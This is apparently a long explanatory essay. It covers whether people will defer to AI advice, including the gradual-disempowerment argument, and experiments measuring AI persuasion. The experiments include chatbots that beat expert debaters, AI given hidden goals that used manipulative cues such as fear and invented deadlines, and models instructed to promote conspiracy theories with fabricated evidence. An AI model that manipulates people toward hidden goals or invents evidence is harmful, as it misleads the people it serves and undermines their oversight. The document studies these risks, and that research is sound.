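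A second opinion doesn't automatically justify doing nothing. The earlier airport calculation assumed a 5 percent chance of a $1 trillion epidemic and a $20 billion closure. If a rival AI put the chance at 0.1 percent, ministers who trusted the two equally would settle on 2.55 percent. The expected loss would then be $25.5 billion, so they should still close the airports. Leaving them open makes sense only if the ministers give the rival AI more than about 61 percent of the weight. Ministers who dread the closure may cite the disagreement without doing this calculation.

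Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, expects rival advisers to agree more than this suggests, because a partisan AI has to get the facts right to be useful to its party. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he gives the example of Republicans who distrusted COVID-19 vaccines. He thinks even an AI made by conservatives, such as Elon Musk's Grok, would have told them that anti-vaccine claims were hurting their own side, because conservatives were dying in disproportionate numbers.

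This argument is good for clients who want to win elections or stay alive, but weaker for clients who want to keep a belief. Shulman himself imagines Iran's ruling clerics discovering that some AI systems weaken their users' faith and others strengthen it. The clerics would choose more of the systems that strengthen faith, use these systems themselves and become more extreme as they competed to show loyalty. They would follow AI advice closely, but after choosing an adviser that would never challenge them.

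Goldhaber describes the opposite outcome in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. If rival leaders all had excellent strategic advice and knew that the others were considering the same advice, they would have less reason to fear a rash move, and the rivalry could turn into cooperation. The advisers could also recommend hardware and institutions that let each side verify what the other was doing. But this requires the rivals to trust a common source, and it is hard to picture Beijing or Washington relying on an adviser trained in the other's country before any such verification exists.

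### How deference could spread

The opposite forecast starts with people skipping checks to save a little time. Suppose a town clerk uses an AI to process building permits. Checking a permit takes $20 worth of the clerk's time, and a mistake that slips through costs the town $500. If the AI gets one permit in ten wrong, each check saves $50 on average and is worth doing. If the error rate falls to one in fifty, a check saves only $10 on average, so a sensible clerk stops checking and all the remaining mistakes get through.

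A mistake that would cost $1 million would still justify a check, provided the clerk could do one. After ten years of approving whatever appears on the screen, the clerk may no longer recognise a bad permit, and the town will have had no reason to train a successor. Deference that began as a convenience would then be hard to reverse.

Competition could push people in the same direction. In one thought experiment, two teams each have their own AI. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same order but insists that its human members stay in charge. The first AI has fewer constraints, so the first team should win, although its human members may no longer be in charge.

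The conclusion depends on the assumption that only the stronger team survives. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One lets its AI decide everything and grows 3 percent a month, while the other makes decisions in meetings and grows 2 percent a month. After five years the first firm is about 80 percent larger. But the second has more than tripled in size and is still in business, and its owners may think keeping control was worth the slower growth. Coming second is more dangerous for an army at war.

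The last reason for deferring to AI is fear of blame. Leaders now have wide discretion because nobody can say exactly when a decision-maker has been irresponsible. Shulman compares this with journalism, where inventing an interview gets a reporter fired but slanted reporting usually doesn't, because there is no agreed standard for it. If tests could show which AI systems had superhuman judgment, and their advice were public, ignoring it would look less like an honest mistake and more like faking a company's accounts. Following it would also protect a politician whose decision turned out badly.

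Shulman hopes for this kind of pressure. He thinks the US government should have spent at least ten times as much on its programme to mass-produce COVID-19 vaccines before trials had finished. In his view, officials held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed, and public AI advice would have protected them from blame. He also imagines junior officials in Wuhan asking an AI about the first unexplained illnesses and learning that they must alert Beijing. Staying silent after that would end their careers. The AI in his example is instructed to serve the Chinese government as a whole, but an official who could choose his own AI might prefer one that helped him keep his job.

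### Losing control by consent

Jan Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of the second forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI rebelled or deliberately sought power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human labour and thought to function. A government that neglects its citizens too badly has trouble finding workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI did all the work better and more cheaply, the government would lose that reason to look after its citizens.

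Control would pass to AI partly because people ask it for advice. In a passage quoted by the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still officially make decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the end point as an effective state run by AI, in which citizens have no way to take part in government. The pressures would also reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers.

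*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that everyone would lose control. A few dozen people run the governments and companies that matter most in AI. If AI systems were truthful and served their users, these leaders could ask whether they were about to lose power. The process is slow, so they would have time to act. The essay considers it far more likely that ordinary people would lose power while a small elite kept it. It also argues that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be wise, just as it is wise not to let a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, obeying AI is a problem only when the AI gives bad advice or serves the wrong people.

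The economist Tyler Cowen is also unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He notes that a lone individual has never had much bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI systems to unite. In their account, people defer to AI because they are competing with one another, and a world with many owners might have more competition.

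Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce resistance. People often push back when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom, which psychologists call reactance, and they form movements and demand new laws. Expectations can also change the outcome. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank, and a widespread belief that AI is taking over could likewise provoke a revolt long before it does. Such a revolt would slow the spread of deference, but it might also lead people to reject sound advice, as the first forecast predicts.

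### The same person, obeying and refusing

The hope that truthful AI would save its users from disempowerment depends on leaders acting on unwelcome news, namely that they must restrain the systems making them rich and powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes this weakness when it tries to build the best case for the view it criticises. In that scenario, people defer to AI on almost everything, but they increasingly choose systems that play down the danger of doing so. A minority keep truthful systems, but the majority treat the warnings as attacks on their own status and ignore rigorous studies of which AI is more reliable. The systems the majority prefer remain accurate on anything users can check.

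The two forecasts are therefore compatible, since the same person could obey AI advice in one case and ignore it in another. Suppose the owner of a fishing fleet lets an AI plan her boats' routes. A new route costs $500 in extra fuel and brings in an extra $5,000 worth of fish if the AI is right. She no longer checks its plans. Then the same AI tells her that the cod will disappear unless she stops fishing for three years. Stopping would cost her $2 million in income, and saving the cod would be worth $1.5 million to her.

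Let t be the probability she gives to the AI being right, G her own gain from following its advice if it is right, and C the cost of following it. If she thinks only of money, she follows the advice when t × G is greater than C. For the route, she follows it whenever t is above 10 percent, so she would obey an AI she hardly trusted. For the cod, she would reject the advice even if she were certain the AI was right, because C is larger than G.

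Lowering her cost of stopping, or increasing what she gains by it, might change her decision even if accuracy can't. Compensation of $1 million would halve her cost, and she would then stop fishing if she were more than two-thirds sure that the AI was right. A way to farm cod cheaply would also lower C, and this is the kind of help Huang and Hassabis hope for. Shulman's public advice would increase her gain from following a correct warning, because she would also avoid the blame for ignoring it.

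She may believe the AI and still refuse. If the other fleets keep fishing, the cod will disappear whatever she does, so she would gain almost nothing by stopping, even though the diagnosis is correct. She would then need an enforceable agreement with her competitors. A few owners who refused to join could ruin it, so persuading half the owners might achieve very little.

C can include more than money. A campaigner who accepts an AI's finding that her cause rests on a mistake may lose her friends and her sense of who she is, and a minister in a similar position may lose office. Such people also have a motive to consult a second AI, which is now easy to do. Fear of blame might not stop them, since a minister can point to whichever AI recommended what the minister already wanted to do.

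REDD-Monitor's *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet* suggests that, without government pressure, oil and gas companies are more likely to use AI to find new deposits than to locate leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. A company that drilled where its AI recommended would be heeding AI advice, but not on the question that climate campaigners want answered.

This pattern is safer in one respect than obeying AI on everything, because people would also resist a hostile or mistaken AI that demanded a great sacrifice. But routine decisions can add up to something important. A minister's AI might shortlist job applicants and draft regulations without threatening the minister's position. After some years it would have shaped who worked in the ministry and what the rules were, and the minister might have no independent way to judge a warning about relying on it.

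### Telling the forecasts apart

Surveys that ask people whether they would listen to an AI are poor evidence for either forecast, because respondents don't have to act on their answers. A better test would give people advice that they must pay to follow, and then raise the price. If people mostly ignore advice that is expensive to follow, fewer should follow it as the price rises, even when they still say they believe it. If they strongly defer to AI, the price should make little difference.

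The test should also include unwelcome advice and deliberate mistakes. Suppose researchers give investors an AI that usually gives sound advice. It sometimes tells them that a favourite holding is safe and sometimes that they should sell it at a loss, and the researchers make some of each kind of advice wrong. Investors who judge advice on its merits would follow the sound advice of both kinds and reject the mistakes. Investors who always defer to the AI would follow all of it. If both forecasts are partly right, investors would accept mistaken reassurance and reject sound advice to sell. An experiment that used only neutral questions, such as guessing the number of beans in a jar, could not reveal this pattern.

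Professionals provide a harder test, because they have expertise of their own and may have to answer for their decisions. The second forecast would gain support if doctors or officials overrode an AI less and less often, missed more of its errors and performed worse when it was switched off. Fewer overrides alone would not be enough, since the AI might simply have improved. The first forecast would gain support if the same professionals accepted help with paperwork but rejected correct advice that threatened their authority or their budgets. Researchers could also compare decisions made after private and public advice. If Shulman is right about blame, officials should be more likely to follow advice that has been published.

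Experimenters cannot put a minister's career at risk, so evidence on the most serious decisions will have to come from real cases. These are rare, and researchers will learn little from them about the AI's influence unless the ministry wrote down its provisional decision before consulting the AI.

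## Do AI systems out-persuade people in experiments?

Persuasion is easier to test than advice to ministers, because experimenters can compare how many opinions a chatbot and a skilled human change. In 2023 the two were about equally persuasive, according to Huang and Wang's review of 121 randomised experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* Newer models change more opinions than skilled humans do, at least when both have to type.

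### Chatbots against experts

Hackenburg and colleagues published the most demanding test in June 2026 and revised it in November. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and the researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data. In the first three, every persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy in a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, told to rely on facts and evidence.

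The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professionals. Some had won the researchers' four-round online persuasion tournament. Others were debaters from world championships, who chose their issues, researched them in advance and practised on real participants. They could earn cash bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, competed for prizes and had a week to prepare.

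AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The canvassers had a persuasive effect of 6.9 points, and the AI's was nearly twice that. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group. No individual human was more persuasive than the AI average.

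Elite debaters still lost to the AI after coaching that let them practise against it, review their own results and see what it would have written at key moments. In 71 percent of their conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, so the humans had not simply chosen the wrong approach.

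### Speed and the number of claims

Shortening the AI's messages and slowing its replies did close the gap. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost 4.2 points and ended up level with the coached debaters.

So the models won by writing more, with little sign that they argued better word for word. The sceptics may still be partly right that gifted humans are already near the limit of verbal persuasion. *This House Debates AI* found a similar balance between humans and an older model, Llama 3.1, which independent raters judged the winner in 51.2 percent of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. But outside an experiment, an AI persuader has no reason to slow down, so the other person would receive all 294 words.

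Typing also put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner's message. People speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters wrote, and in a spoken conversation an AI has to go at a pace the listener can follow. The AI's lead might be smaller on the phone or at the door, although none of these experiments tested that.

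Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false. At full speed, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the speed limit cut this to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 or 7.

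The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Differences in the average number of claims per conversation accounted statistically for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no detectable advantage over humans. When they counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. If truth were what persuaded people, accurate claims should have predicted the effect better than all claims did.

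The fit used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. By the same rule, the AI would need about 114 claims to gain another 4.2 points, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation. Few readers could keep up with that, so making claims faster would not alone make an AI irresistible.

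None of this proves that the claims themselves persuaded people. The speed limit was a true experiment, but it changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims. The R² comes from only 13 averages, and persuaders who make many claims may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Even if the number of claims does matter, it could be because each claim adds a little weight, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any item. In that last case, an AI could persuade people with claims that hardly bear on the question. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

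### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did vary the instructions in an earlier experiment, published in Science as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models told to supply facts and evidence made the most claims and had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Because the assignment was random, the instruction must have caused the gain, though it could have changed a model's tone and structure as well as the number of claims it made.

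The gain in persuasion came with a drop in accuracy. When told to give facts, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, down from 78 percent under the other instructions. This drop doesn't show that the false claims helped to persuade anyone, and in one arm of the experiment, a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

Personalising the arguments made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases trained them on details such as age, gender and party. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. People seem to respond to the same arguments in much the same way, as Coppock, Hill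 and Vavreck found with political advertisements. These results count against the popular fear that AI will find and exploit each person's particular weaknesses, but a questionnaire provides far less information about a person than a week of conversations with a chatbot would.

Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from conversation either. The larger study is more convincing on this point. Its conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

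Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted was most likely to change the participant's mind. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved on their own, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations brought no significant gain.

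This weakens the argument that AI can't get the feedback it needs to become a master persuader. Survey answers given minutes after a chat are quick and cheap to collect, and a model can learn from them. But it learns only how to change the answers people give right away.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a system combining the best model, instruction and training would shift people's views by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. Almost a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

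### A result that doesn't fit

Telling models to give facts does not always make them more persuasive, which weakens the case for claim density. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction and found no overall benefit. They measured the share of participants who supported a policy, or opposed it if that was the chatbot's aim. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this share by 20.3 percentage points with the fact-giving instruction, compared with 17.4 with a plain one. But the instruction reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0.

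They also had an AI rate how heavily 4,790 conversations used each of ten strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable link with changes in attitude. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant phone a representative, had the strongest link. This may be partly because suggesting a phone call makes more sense once a participant has started to agree.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of sources and numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, and a chatbot can make many claims without citing a source. GPT-5 may also have made plenty of claims under the plain instruction and become duller when told to supply facts. Still, if facts were the main reason AI is persuasive, telling one of the leading models to supply them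 should not have reduced its effect by almost half. For now, claim density is a good explanation of why AI beat the humans in one series of experiments, but it is less certain to explain why one model is more persuasive than another.

### Elections and advertisements

Opinions on policy are easier to change than votes. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate.

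Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants. According to Scientific American, the effects there were larger than in the United States. The largest effects, in double digits, were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding about party labels in human campaigns. American voters had also spent months hearing about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

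These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Vigilance, in the sense of becoming hard to persuade once you know that someone is trying to persuade you, did not fully protect them.

Two or three points may still be more than a campaign gets from its advertisements. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a real advocacy video on a proposal to let immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video raised the share of participants in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots, but the researchers adapted the video figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had left their video blank.

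The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which would take about four minutes to read aloud, and participants wrote back. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time they had with each person.

### Giving money away

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give up money as well as change their opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral chat, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

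Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. A few more people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from donors giving more.

Facts about an issue had worked on opinions, but in the earlier study of petitions they were the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The researchers therefore told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, for example what a given sum pays for. The canvassers had experience but no such instruction, so the result reflects the researchers' knowledge of what works as well as the AI's skill. An ordinary campaign could copy the instruction, though.

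The trial provides little evidence about harm, since the money went to a reputable charity and nobody could lose more than £1. It does show that AI's advantage extends beyond opinions to behaviour. The result may not apply to the retired teacher's savings, because people may think much harder about £200,000 than about giving away 20 pence.

### Months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back for a follow-up, which, unlike the main experiments, they had not registered in advance. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

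The effect on donations faded even more. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

Other experiments had earlier follow-ups. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the election experiments at about a third. If an effect of 12.9 points lost 60 percent of its size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 1.9 points remained. This suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change lasts, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

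An old doubt about such studies is that participants may just be telling researchers what they want to hear. The effect that remained after ten months also helps to answer this doubt, because people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for that long.

Whether fading makes AI persuasion harmless depends on the decision. A voter whom a chatbot wins over in March will probably have drifted most of the way back by November. But if the teacher transfers her savings while she is still convinced, it won't help her if the effect fades later. Nobody has yet run these experiments long enough to find out whether people who talk to an assistant every day would have their opinions renewed before they fade, or would get bored and stop listening.

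### Knowing that it's a machine

Many proposals for regulating AI would require labels on AI-written text, partly in the hope that people will be more careful with it. The evidence that labels have this effect is poor. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's opinions changed.

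People may even be easier to persuade in a conversation when they believe they are talking to an AI. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. The only difference was whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result.

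The researchers trace this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. Many people told them there is little point in arguing with a chatbot because it has no real opinions, or has fixed ones. When people stop arguing, they also stop producing the objections that would have protected their own view. In related research, Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to a message they disagree with when they think it comes from an AI, because they expect it to be better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be (Stanford University, 2025).

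This could explain why the labels had no effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants read a single message and had nobody to argue with. But *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that it doesn't explain, in which people did talk back and it made no difference whether they thought their partner was a machine or a person. Perhaps believers in a conspiracy theory will defend it against anyone, whereas few people feel strongly about the best time to exercise.

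A more specific warning seems to reduce persuasion more than a plain label does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics after they heard it was politically biased. The warning made people more resistant to information that most academic economists accept, the same mistake the ministers make in the airport case.

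Tomaino's finding also complicates the explanation of why AI beats human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants who their partner was, but a partner who produces 294 words in under a second is easy to identify as an AI. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. If people argue more with a partner they think is human, part of the slower AI's 4.2-point loss may have come from participants arguing back more rather than from the AI making fewer claims.

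### Volunteers, strangers and small stakes

All of these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Someone who signs up for surveys and reads a stranger's arguments for 14 minutes may be easier to persuade than someone who would close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept its lead in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, which suggests that the lead holds across ages and political views, but none of the subgroups included people who never volunteer for studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, both doubt that the advantage carries over to ordinary life.

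The human side of the comparison was also limited. None of the persuaders were experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and none worked face to face, where a canvasser can read someone's expression or win them over with a smile.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Most people would give more weight to a text from a sister or a family doctor than to one from a champion debater, so an AI that is more persuasive than the debater might still be less persuasive than the sister. But an assistant becomes more familiar to people the longer they use it.

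## Can AI lead people to false beliefs and costly choices?

Most of those experiments measured political opinions, and researchers can't classify a change of opinion as a mistake. To study harm, they need tasks in which some answers are wrong or some choices leave people worse off. AI can mislead people in such tasks, but ethics rules keep the stakes small. Evidence about serious harm must come from real cases, where it is much harder to tell what the AI caused.

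### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz. Some took it alone, while others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

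Every question had two possible answers. Some tested general knowledge, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a civilisation called the Shiamesh. Others were about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 each, twice the basic fee.

People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had less effect in both directions, with accuracy at 78 and 62 percent.

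Claude's honest advice raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its dishonest advice lowered it by 15.1, so the advice had to be honest more than 55 percent of the time for them to benefit overall. People who got 70 percent right on their own had only 30 points to gain but 70 to lose, so the larger loss doesn't mean that lies were more persuasive than the truth. Honest advice removed about 41 percent of their mistakes, while dishonest advice turned about 22 percent of their right answers into wrong ones.

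An expanded version of the paper adds a second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and new questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when honest and lowered it by 17.5 when dishonest. It would have had to be honest about two-thirds of the time to raise accuracy overall. It was better than the human persuaders at misleading people but not at helping them.

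Quiz takers became harder to fool as they went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. People followed dishonest AI advice less and less often but kept following honest advice. Nobody told them the right answers until the end, so this supports Mercier's view that listeners are vigilant. But about half the advice was dishonest, which gave them far more chances to notice than the politician whose AI told one lie among 200 surprising claims would have had.

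The quiz meets the standard of informed reversal almost by design, because people competing for an accuracy prize would have picked the right answer if they had known it. It barely meets the standard of material loss. Bad advice reduced a person's chance of winning a prize, but the fifty prizes averaged only about 70 pence per person across the roughly 700 quiz takers with persuaders. The researchers did not ask whether anyone regretted their answers.

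### Investments, supplements and hidden goals

In nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues used decisions closer to everyday life than trivia questions. The studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two health supplements. They then either read one-sided information cards or talked with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option.

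The researchers gave the AI the same kind of hidden goal under two sets of instructions. Under explicit steering, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A second AI then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented deadlines and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

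The AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, so a goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. These percentages are rough because the judge matched human labels on only 57 percent of a set of difficult examples, though it did much better on clear ones.

Many participants began on the opposite side from the one the AI or the cards favoured. The share of them who changed sides was:

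| Task | Information cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy task, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but did not significantly change any of the outcomes. Participants were less likely to move in the direction the AI was steering them in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the AI maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, so appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the AI may have used them when participants were already resisting. In the health task, however, explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering, and in the finance task it strengthened more people's existing preferences.

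The AI did worst on health. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Neither kind of steering significantly increased the number of people who gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards gave analysts' views. The weak result is therefore poor evidence that people are safe from bad medical advice.

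Participants in the finance task could also keep a real bonus of $1 or £1, or invest some or all of it. About 52 percent of those who read the cards invested at least some, compared with 60 to 62 percent of those who talked to the AI. The AI changed how people said they would use their money, but it did not necessarily harm them. The British and American participants understood that investing could double the bonus, leave it unchanged or halve it. Investing would therefore make money on average if a loss was less than twice as likely as a gain.

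The study doesn't clearly meet any of the three standards. Nobody lost savings, and the funds and supplements were fictitious. Testing for informed reversal would have required another group that received balanced information, and the researchers did not ask about regret. They kept the stakes low for ethical reasons and explained the deception to everyone afterwards. They did show process harm, since the AI used manipulative tactics on people who did not know its goal.

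### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory is a better test of harm than persuading them to choose one reasonable fund over another, because most conspiracy theories are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The researchers' fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

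The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a 0–100 scale, it raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against one, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions, and its safeguards hardly ever stopped it from promoting a theory. Measured by average belief, truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood.

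In the first experiment, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, a difference the averages don't show. Of this group, 16 percent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for a theory. False arguments mostly persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the case against it led more people to abandon it.

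The third experiment added an instruction that the AI use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in the case for a theory fell from 23 percent to 6 percent, and belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The instruction did not clearly affect how well the AI argued against theories. Part of the improvement came from the roughly one in seven conversations in which the AI did not make the case for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did make the case, it had only 64 percent of its earlier effect.

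The remaining effect suggests that fact-checking may not be enough. The AI could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, like a chatbot that never mentions the founder's bankruptcies.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence:

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims | Average change in belief |
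|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward. Among the other three models, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Claude had the largest effect, though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can be more persuasive without inventing more evidence.

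People were more careful about what they would tell others. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it. That share rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it, and the rise could have been chance. People may worry about their reputation when they repeat a doubtful claim in public. This caution would slow the spread of a false belief, but it wouldn't protect someone who acted on the belief privately, as the teacher did.

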